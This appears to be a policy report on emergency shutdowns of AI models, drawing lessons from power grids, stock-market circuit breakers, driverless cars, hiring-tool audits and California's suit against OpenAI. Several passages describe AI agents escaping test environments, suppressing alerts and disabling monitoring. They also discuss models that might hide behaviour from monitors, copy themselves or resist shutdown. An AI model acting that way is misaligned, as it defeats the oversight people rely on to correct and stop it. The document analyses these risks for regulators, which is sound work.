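Most of the larger effects critics described were predictions. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Experts warned that AI companies might remove abilities that defenders need, leaving Chinese hackers with better tools. A company afraid of a sudden ban would have a reason to do this, but the only documented change in this case is Anthropic's stricter classifier.

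The order against the Claude models may also have pressured companies to take part in a voluntary process for showing the government new models before release. President Trump had set up that process in a June 2 executive order, which expressly rejected mandatory licensing. In July, Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models if they do not take part. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The timing suggests that the order may have influenced OpenAI, but the company might have agreed anyway.

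### What other shutdown orders can take from the case

An official who wants to restrict only some users should first ask the company which users it can separate, and how quickly. Companies usually know a customer's account and organisation, but few know every user's nationality. If the order must depend on information the company doesn't record, the official should allow time to collect it, or accept that the order will probably shut the model down for everyone. The same applies to the emergency powers now before Congress and the California legislature.

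A narrower measure aimed at what the model does can avoid the need to sort Americans from foreigners. The new classifier applies the same rule to both and leaves most of the model's functions running. But it took more than two weeks to build, test and agree on, so it could not have replaced an immediate stop. A graduated response would need such measures ready in advance.

The case also provides a rare measurement of how quickly a company can shut down hosted models. Anthropic took two offline worldwide within about four and a half hours of receiving a written order. But the company was willing to comply and had working controls, and its models did not resist, so the case provides little evidence about stopping an escaped agent or an open-weight model.

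The harm to customers from this shutdown may also be a poor guide to the harm from others. Fable had been available for only three days, and most customers could presumably return to the model they had used the week before. Cutting off a model that hospitals and utilities had relied on for a year could do much more damage.

No one can tell from one case whether the order made the public safer. If the models had stayed online, an attacker might have found a broader bypass during those 18 days, or nothing might have happened. The government also had an unusually bad relationship with Anthropic, which it had already labelled a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of the company's models. A company on better terms with officials might have received a few more days to fix the problem, and the public might never have lost access.

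## How mandatory automatic stops have worked in power grids, stock markets and driverless cars

Governments and industry bodies have also required automatic stops in power grids, stock markets and driverless cars, with more mixed results than for the elevator, bus and train brakes that Brad Smith cited. These stops may be a better guide to AI, because many units can stop at once and other people depend on those units.

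### Why train brakes work

Early railroads employed brakemen who climbed from car to car and turned a hand brake on each. George Westinghouse's automatic air brake, developed in the 1870s, replaced this work with a system controlled by compressed air in a pipe that ran the length of the train. Each car also carried its own tank of air. If a hose burst or the train broke in two, the pressure in the pipe dropped, and a valve on each car used the air in the tank to apply the brakes. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required US railroads to fit enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control a train without brakemen.

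The air brake shares the elevator brake's main advantages: a fault triggers it directly, stopping is nearly always safer than carrying on, and the law required a device that already worked. Signals also hold back the train behind, and the cars should all brake at once because they are coupled together. Passengers have no reason to do anything dangerous just before the train stops.

Even so, a stationary train is not always safe. In 2000, a fire on a mountain railway at Kaprun in Austria burned through the hydraulic lines. The loss of pressure stopped the train inside a tunnel, and 155 people died.

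### Germany's solar panels and the 50.2 hertz rule

Europe's power grid runs at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second. The frequency rises when generators supply more power than people are using, and falls when they supply less. German technical rules required the inverters that connect solar panels to the local network to switch off as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 hertz.

Automatically switching off solar panels made sense when there were few of them. It removed a little surplus power and helped prevent panels from feeding a stretch of line that had become separated from the grid, where repair crews might be working.

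Then subsidies made solar power popular. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from a German grid-technology body, counted about 315,000 solar systems larger than 10 kilowatts that had started operating since September 2005. Together they could produce about 9 gigawatts, an average of 29 kilowatts each. The continental European grid keeps about 3 gigawatts of fast reserve for a sudden loss of supply. If a modest surplus had pushed the frequency to 50.2 hertz on a sunny day, the inverters could have shut off together, removing about three times as much power as the reserve could replace.

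The shortage could then have set off another automatic stop, because other small power plants had to disconnect if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz. According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economy ministry, this would have removed 27 gigawatts and left grid operators unable to stabilise the system, possibly causing a complete blackout.

An inverter could pass its own test and still contribute to this problem. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, by the certification company DNV, recommends testing the whole system as well as its components.

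FNN considered several repairs, including making inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose, or making different types of inverter switch off at different frequencies. If engineers divided the 9 gigawatts equally among ten frequencies, each step would remove 0.9 gigawatts, which the reserve could cover. The later steps would be unnecessary if the earlier ones had removed the surplus.

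The German government chose staged disconnection for existing solar systems above 10 kilowatts, which left out smaller ones such as those on most family homes. Its ordinance took effect on July 26, 2012, and made network operators responsible for the refit, according to *Systemstabilitätsverordnung in Kraft getreten* (2012), a bulletin from the energy industry association BDEW.

The work took years. pv magazine (2014) reported that about 200,000 systems had been refitted by August 2014. About 90,000 medium-sized systems had been due for an upgrade by that May, but the work fell behind because it involved network operators, owners, installers and inverter manufacturers. FNN puts the total at 315,000 systems, while NS Energy puts it at about 400,000. The government later had to order changes at about 21,000 other plants to deal with the 49.5 hertz problem.

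Engineers identified the danger before it caused a blackout, so the damage it might have done can only be estimated, but the refit is a documented cost of the original rule. The repair seems to work. Since 2018, inverters across Europe have had to reduce their output gradually, and Clean Energy Wire reports that this has already helped stabilise the grid on some occasions.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

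A stock market circuit breaker halts trading after a large price change so that investors have time to take in news and reconsider before they sell in a panic. China introduced one at the start of 2016, after a crash the previous summer. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, rose or fell by 5%, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and if it moved by 7%, the market would close for the day.

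On January 4, the first trading day of the year, the index fell far enough to trigger both halts. It did so again on January 7, and the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker from January 8, after four trading days.

One explanation is the "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell because they expect a halt. A trader who expects to be unable to sell later has a reason to sell now if:

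chance of a halt × loss expected while trading is stopped > extra cost of selling immediately

For example, suppose the index has fallen by 4% and a trader sees a 50% chance of a halt. If a halt happens, the trader expects to lose another 4% before being able to sell again, so waiting carries an expected loss of 2%. If selling immediately would lower the price received by only 1%, selling is the better choice. That sale pushes the index closer to the threshold, which gives the next trader a stronger reason to sell.

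*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this process mathematically by comparing a market that has a circuit breaker with an otherwise identical one that doesn't, as MIT Sloan explains. In the model, the circuit breaker generally lowers prices. As the market approaches the threshold, prices also become much more volatile, trading increases sharply and a halt becomes more likely. The paper reports that its analysis of market data supports these predictions.

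*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined Chinese stocks that hit their own daily price ceilings during the market collapse. On one measure, the pull towards those ceilings was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the circuit breaker's threshold. But this result comes from a small group of stocks and concerns price ceilings, whereas the circuit breaker was mainly meant to control falling prices. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts on January 4 and 7 failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information, and contributed to volatility and speculation.

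However, a magnet effect is hard to separate from an ordinary panic, because a market close to its threshold is already falling quickly. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including weak manufacturing figures and a falling currency. Removing the market-wide circuit breaker did not end the falls either. Shanghai's main index dropped 6.4% on January 26.

The American experience also suggests that one halt does not always lead to another. US trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%. In March 2020, the index reached the 7% threshold on four days but did not reach 13% on any of them. Chen still questioned whether so many pauses were necessary during a major economic shock.

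The Chinese rule probably made a bad week worse, but the evidence does not show by how much. Its most avoidable flaw was the small gap between its two thresholds. After the first halt, the index had to fall only another two percentage points for trading to stop until the next day. In the United States, the index must fall another six points after the first halt to trigger the second.

Triggering halts based on how volatile prices are, rather than how far they have fallen, might also reduce the side effects, as it does in the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*. China's regulators removed the mechanism instead of redesigning it, which was quicker but left the market without the pause they had wanted.

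### What a failing driverless car has to do

A driverless car that cannot safely continue its trip is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition". *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' (DMV) 2026 rules, defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to describe how a car with a dangerous system failure would come to a controlled stop. The description must include moving a safe distance from active traffic lanes "to the extent practicable".

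Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the "minimal risk condition" does not guarantee the lowest possible risk, despite its name. The car only has to be stable and stationary. Stopping immediately can block a road, while moving out of the way can be dangerous if the car has misunderstood its surroundings. Cruise and Waymo, which both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, each had a serious problem with one of these options.

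#### The Cruise crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. Koopman reconstructed what happened next from reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 seconds after | The car stops with her underneath |
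| 1.83 seconds | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect, but the car is already moving |
| 5.8 seconds | The car detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 seconds | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and did not recognise that a person was under the car. The car reached 7.7 mph while pulling over, and might have dragged her up to 100 feet if a slipping wheel had not made it stop.

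The car had already stopped once, and waiting a few seconds would have given the remote staff a chance to keep it there. Koopman thinks the wait would have been justified even if the car blocked traffic. He suggests, plausibly, that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because of public criticism of earlier breakdowns.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. After a crash, the cars might pull over "instead of remaining stationary", according to Cruise's description of the defect, quoted in a summary by NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. In the separate recall notice, NHTSA (2023) warned that further movement after a crash could increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Cruise could fix the defect by sending new software to the cars, which was much easier than visiting hundreds of thousands of solar installations.

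California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because of the car's response to the crash and partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed that the car had pulled over afterward and dragged a pedestrian. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission, found that employees had played or tried to play the full video for regulators. But connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and the employees did not point out the dragging.

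#### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's cars stopped at traffic lights that had gone dark, and that some stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. The cars handled about 7,000 dark signals successfully, Waymo said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But they sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and Waymo could not keep up with the requests, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

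A check that works well for one car can fail when many cars need it at once. Suppose ten workers each take a minute to answer a request. They can handle two requests a minute without a queue, but if 200 cars ask at once, the last one waits 20 minutes for an answer, possibly in the middle of an intersection. These numbers are hypothetical because Waymo's statement did not give its staffing or waiting times.

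Waymo had its cars park and returned them to their depots in waves. It paused service on Saturday evening and resumed on Sunday afternoon. It then announced a software update to help cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". The update should reduce the number of stalled cars, but it also removes some human checks, so Waymo has to be right that the cars need fewer of them.

The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that in an earthquake, flood or fire, hundreds of stationary robotaxis could get in the way of emergency crews. The California Public Utilities Commission confirmed that it was reviewing the incident, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

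Cruise designed its cars to move after hitting someone, and Waymo designed its cars to request confirmation at dark signals. The law required neither design, but both companies were trying to meet broader safety duties. The cases are therefore better evidence about how a general duty to stop safely can fail in practice than about the wording of any one rule.

#### California's new rules

California's new driverless car rules, adopted on April 28, 2026, treat stopping as a possible hazard as well as a safe outcome. Companies must now report a "vehicle immobilization" when a car stops in an active lane and needs a human to drive or retrieve it, even if the car has reached its minimal risk condition.

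Since July 1, companies have also had to certify that:

- remote staff will answer emergency officials within 30 seconds
- the staff can immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs
- the company will tell its fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes of an official's request

These provisions address the problem of stationary cars, but they depend on communications. The company must send the order within two minutes, though the rule does not guarantee that every car will have left by then. Manufacturers must also describe their backup arrangements for a lost connection, which would matter in another power cut.

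The power cut did not prompt most of these changes. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) shows that the department began taking comments on a draft in April 2025, and that the emergency-area rule implements a state law from 2024.

The rules also let the DMV restrict where, when and how a company's cars operate, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). On November 11, 2026, the department barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reported that several had driven into a closed construction zone and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars controlling traffic.

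The DMV's definition of an imminent hazard is useful for drafting shutdown laws. It requires a substantial likelihood that a severe injury may occur, or become worse, if officials wait for an investigation to finish. Officials can therefore act before anyone is hurt, but they need more than a general suspicion of danger.

The order was also fairly narrow. Waymo could keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week, and could test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo says its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Even if that is right, an average across all roads does not show that the cars can handle a freeway construction zone. But the order also affected passengers outside California, because Waymo chose to pause driverless freeway rides in other states.

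### When stopping is safe

The table compares the cases on three conditions that a drafter could check before requiring an automatic stop.

| Automatic stop | Is it safe to stand still? | What if many units stop together? | Do people act in anticipation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train brake | Usually, but not in a burning tunnel | The cars of one train should stop together | They have little reason to |
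| Solar inverter | Yes, for one system | The grid may lose more power than it can replace | No, the inverter reacts to frequency alone |
| Stock market halt | Investors cannot sell, and prices cannot adjust | The rule stops everyone on purpose | Probably, though the size of the effect is uncertain |
| Driverless car | It depends on the road and what is around or under the car | Cars may block streets, and remote staff may be too busy to help | The Cruise and Waymo cases provide no evidence of this |

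An AI system may meet these conditions in one use, such as writing letters, and fail them in another, such as running a water utility's pump. If many utilities use the same model, a shutdown could leave them all looking for help at once, much like Waymo's cars. A regulator would have to test a simultaneous shutdown to find this problem, because each utility might pass a test on its own.

Staggering the shutdown could help, but the German solution only partly applies to AI, because a single copy of a model that is breaking into computer networks could do far more harm in a few extra minutes than a single solar inverter would. Staggering therefore makes more sense for a precautionary shutdown, such as one over a newly discovered flaw, than for stopping an attack in progress. Where a staggered shutdown is safe, hospitals and utilities could get extra time to switch to a backup.

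Restarting also needs a plan. FNN's options specified when inverters would reconnect, based on the grid frequency or a delay, because a sudden return of all their power could disturb the grid again. AI agents that all resumed work after an outage might overload other services or act on outdated information. A law could require companies to restore service in stages and check the agents' unfinished tasks first.

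The comparison with AI is weakest when the system being stopped can anticipate the stop. Traders may react to an approaching halt, but the fall in the market index remains visible. An AI model might hide its behaviour from a monitor, or copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Train brakes and inverters do not face this problem, so their success is little evidence of whether a shutdown mechanism would work against an AI system that resisted it. Customers who expect a shutdown might also move their work to another company's model and overload it, though this is only a prediction.

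Older automatic stops also rely on simple measurements. An inverter responds to frequency, a stock market circuit breaker to an index and an air brake to pressure. An automatic trigger for AI would have to use a proxy for danger, such as unauthorised access to a particular system, and could miss a new kind of failure.

A badly designed stop is easier to repair in some AI systems than in others. A company that hosts its own model can change the shutdown settings centrally, much as Cruise updated its cars. Repairing the stop in an open-weight model would be harder than Germany's refit, because German network operators knew where the solar panels were, but nobody has a complete list of the people who have downloaded a model's weights.

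## Proving and enforcing compliance

A German solar inverter could pass its certification test and still help to black out the grid, so a law that imposes a duty must also specify what counts as proof of compliance. If a developer must be able to stop a hosted model within ten minutes, for example, a regulator could accept five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
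|---|---|---|
| Document | The company has a shutdown procedure and has named the people who may use it | Whether the procedure works |
| Self-assessment | The company's engineers say they have checked each step | Faults they did not look for, or would rather not report |
| Drill | The model stopped in, say, six minutes that day | Copies the drill left out, and emergencies unlike the drill |
| Outside audit | Someone else has examined the procedure, the records or a drill | Anything the company did not show the auditor |
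| Inspection | Officials have seen the controls for themselves, perhaps without warning | Problems between visits, or ones that officials lack the skill to recognise |

Only the drill directly tests the result. But a company that knows the date can put its best engineers on duty. It will also want to spare its customers an outage, so it may stop only a small share of its traffic, which would not show whether the controls work in every data centre at once.

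A few successful drills prove less than they seem to. If a shutdown mechanism fails one time in ten, the chance that it passes three drills in a row is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%

A regulator would need to see 29 drills without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in ten, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below one in a hundred. Both figures assume that the drills resemble real emergencies. A regulator would probably learn more from a handful of unannounced drills under difficult conditions than from 29 easy ones.

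An AI system might also recognise a drill, accept it, and still resist a real shutdown. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

California's November 2026 recommendations would require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut models down in an emergency, according to the Lost Coast Outpost. This goes further than requiring a written plan, but the legislature would still have to decide how often developers must give the demonstration, who observes it and how much notice developers get.

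### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City chose outside audits and publication for a different problem, bias in hiring software. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. An employer that uses one must:

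- have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex
- post a summary of the results on its website
- tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, and what the tool assesses

The notice must also explain how to ask for a different selection process, although the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it.

The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is:

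0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7

Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and still comply. But that ratio would also be evidence for anyone who wanted to sue the employer for discrimination.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software, but one would not need an audit if it said its recruiters gave more weight to interviews. The law provides no formal way to challenge the employer's decision, and the city keeps no central collection of audits.

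### What 391 employers published

In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had none open at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
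| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. It would be easy to conclude that the other 380 were breaking the law, but an employer might have published nothing because it:

- did not use such a tool
- used one but had decided that the law did not cover it
- had not heard of the law, or was still looking for an auditor
- had sent its notices directly to applicants
- had posted the documents somewhere the students did not find
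- had an audit and had chosen not to publish it

Some employers that published nothing broke the law and some did not, and an outsider cannot tell which did. The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had published something, but they could not calculate the share that complied, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

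The study has limits. Its sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see any notices sent after an application. The law was also only a few months old. But publication still seemed rare a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, but found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

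The audits that employers published looked unusually good. *Null Compliance* found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. These findings are what researchers would expect if employers were hiding bad results, but they do not prove it.

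One employer told the researchers that, to comply, it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs. The researchers could not establish whether the employer's applicants got fairer treatment as a result, because nobody has to audit human recruiters.

### The comptroller's check on the enforcers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. Job seekers rarely know whether a covered tool has assessed them, so few can complain.

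In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls about hiring tools that the comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

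That comparison is stronger evidence of weak enforcement than the Cornell figures, because both reviews covered the same companies. The 17 violations were only potential ones, but the department had also failed to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. It accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including one to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

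A shutdown law could easily repeat the design of Local Law 144 by letting developers decide for themselves that a model is not covered, without telling anyone. An official who found no drill report would then not know whether one was required. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring every large developer to file a short statement for each model, saying whether the law covers it and, if not, why. Officials could then investigate false statements.

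### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The auditor of a hiring tool can at least calculate a ratio. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of an AI system, and that companies do not usually make safety claims in a form that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. She worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it.

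Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows the difficulty. In one section, the company argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was unlikely. It reasons that the models probably could not do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if it was wrong about that.

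In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with the report, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

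A regulator who asked only whether the risk was low would have passed the model. That result would be little evidence that the next model is safe, because limited ability stops being a safeguard as models improve.

The review had weaknesses too. METR called it "relatively lightweight", and it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, although it did neither.

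METR had much better access for two assessments it published in November, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers have to trust its account of what the redacted evidence shows.

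### Who chooses the auditor

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR employees with such ties.

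Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want the companies to keep working with them.

The October review is some evidence against the harshest version of this criticism, since METR published an unflattering verdict on a company that could have blocked publication. But we can't tell from one published review how an auditor would behave if a company threatened to end the relationship.

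Governor Newsom has accelerated the work on California's two auditor laws, AB 1405, which creates the registry, and SB 813, which sets standards. The November recommendations would go further in three ways:

- Independent auditors would have to test AI models.
- The state would license the auditors, and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or lacked technical expertise.
- The state would consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that companies no longer chose their own.

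Assignment would most directly address the pressure that Saurous described, because an auditor would not lose its next job by annoying a company. Companies would still pay the fees, plus a surcharge to fund a public computing cluster, but that matters less if they cannot choose who receives the money. Assignment would do little about friendships or shared offices, so the state would have to address those through its licensing conditions.

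Licensing officials can check an auditor's independence more easily than its competence. They can find out whether the auditor owns shares in a company or used to work there. But if Cotra is right about the science, nobody yet knows what a competent audit of loss-of-control risk should include, so a licence could give official approval to weak methods.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed that SB 53 require annual outside audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the bill had been weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

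### Reporting incidents within 48 hours

Incident reports let officials compare a company's claims with what happened. A proposal would shorten California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. A company may not know what went wrong by then, so the state would need to accept a brief first notice and a fuller account later.

The shorter deadline would help only with incidents that the company has noticed and that the law covers. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it became aware of it only when Hugging Face got in touch, days later. If the clock starts when the company discovers an incident, a 48-hour deadline would have produced no report while the attack was under way. It could also discourage companies from looking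 closely for incidents.

The state has also said that the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so no deadline applied. The July 2025 draft of the bill might have covered the breach, because that draft counted any loss of control that caused injury or damaged property. The enacted law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The November recommendations would shorten the deadline and expand what companies have to report, and the expansion would matter more for an incident like this one.

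### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the breach in August 2026. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on November 16.

California's suit against OpenAI rests on two general laws (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure, closely watched environments, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The second is public nuisance law, under which the state argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who depends on a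 computer connected to the internet.

The first page of the complaint cites both of these laws but not SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes. As with the June order against Anthropic, officials used an older law that was not written for frontier AI.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. How much that comes to depends on what the court counts. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the penalty would be:

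80 × $2,500 = $200,000

That sum would be negligible for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each misled customer as a separate violation, a million customers would bring the total to $2.5 billion. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for breaches of its own narrower duties. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could affect the company more than either law's penalties.

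No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI company has identified. It said it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent report, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, even an investigator with subpoena power can struggle to get the records that would show whether the allegations are true.

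SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in 2026, so authorities have had little time to build an enforcement record.

### Whether publication helps

Critics of disclosure rules expect companies to comply only superficially or to avoid the rules, and some evidence from New York supports both predictions. One employer posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool.

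Something similar may have happened with frontier models. SB 53 makes a developer's published framework binding, which gives the developer a reason to promise less in it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its voluntary safety policy. According to Calvin, the framework contains no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended having separate documents as necessary for flexibility. An official enforcing SB 53 would have to work with the weaker one.

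But publication has also exposed problems that companies and regulators had missed or played down. The comptroller's staff found the 17 potential violations in bias audits that employers had posted. METR could dispute Anthropic's reasoning because Anthropic had written it down. The same risk report revealed an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses along with several other admissions. California's complaint uses OpenAI's own reports, including one that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

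That last example also shows why a company might prefer to say nothing. A rational company publishes bad news only if:

chance of being caught hiding it × penalty for hiding it > expected cost of publishing it

Local Law 144 fails this test for an employer with a seriously biased tool. A continuing violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If publishing a bad audit created a 20% chance of losing a $5 million discrimination case, the expected cost would be $1 million. The employer would save money by hiding the audit even if the city were certain to catch it that year.

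A duty to publish the results of shutdown drills would give companies a reason to withhold reports of failed ones, because anyone the model later harmed could use those reports as evidence. Lawmakers could set the penalty for a missing report well above what a company would likely lose by publishing an embarrassing one. They could also have an official attend the drill, so that the company didn't control the only record of what happened.

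## Measuring effects on companies and users

Companies can comply fully with a law that does nothing for the public, or that costs more than it is worth. Anyone who wants to know a law's effects has to ask four questions:

- What did supporters and critics predict?
- What changed?
- How does that compare with similar companies or people that the law did not cover?
- What else could explain the difference?

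The usual calculation is:

effect of the law = change in the covered group − change in the comparison group

If job adverts for AI engineers fall by 10% in a state with a new AI law and by 8% in similar states without one, the law can explain only about two percentage points of the fall. Even this estimate assumes that nothing else affected adverts in just one of the groups. Claimed benefits need the same test. If complaints about biased hiring fall equally in both groups, the decline should not be attributed to the law.

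### Colorado's AI Act, which never took effect

In May 2024, Colorado passed a law on the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as in jobs, housing and health care. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. They also had to do annual impact assessments, run risk management programmes and notify the attorney general of discrimination, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

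Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect. In 2025 they could not agree on a revision, so they postponed the law instead (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Polis signs the law, which is due to start in February 2026 |
| 2025 special session | Legislators move the start to June 30, 2026 |
| October 2025 | Polis sets up a working group |
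| March 2026 | The group publishes a proposal |
| April 2026 | The AI company xAI sues to challenge the law |
| May 14, 2026 | Polis signs a replacement, SB 26-189 |
| January 1, 2027 | The replacement is due to start |

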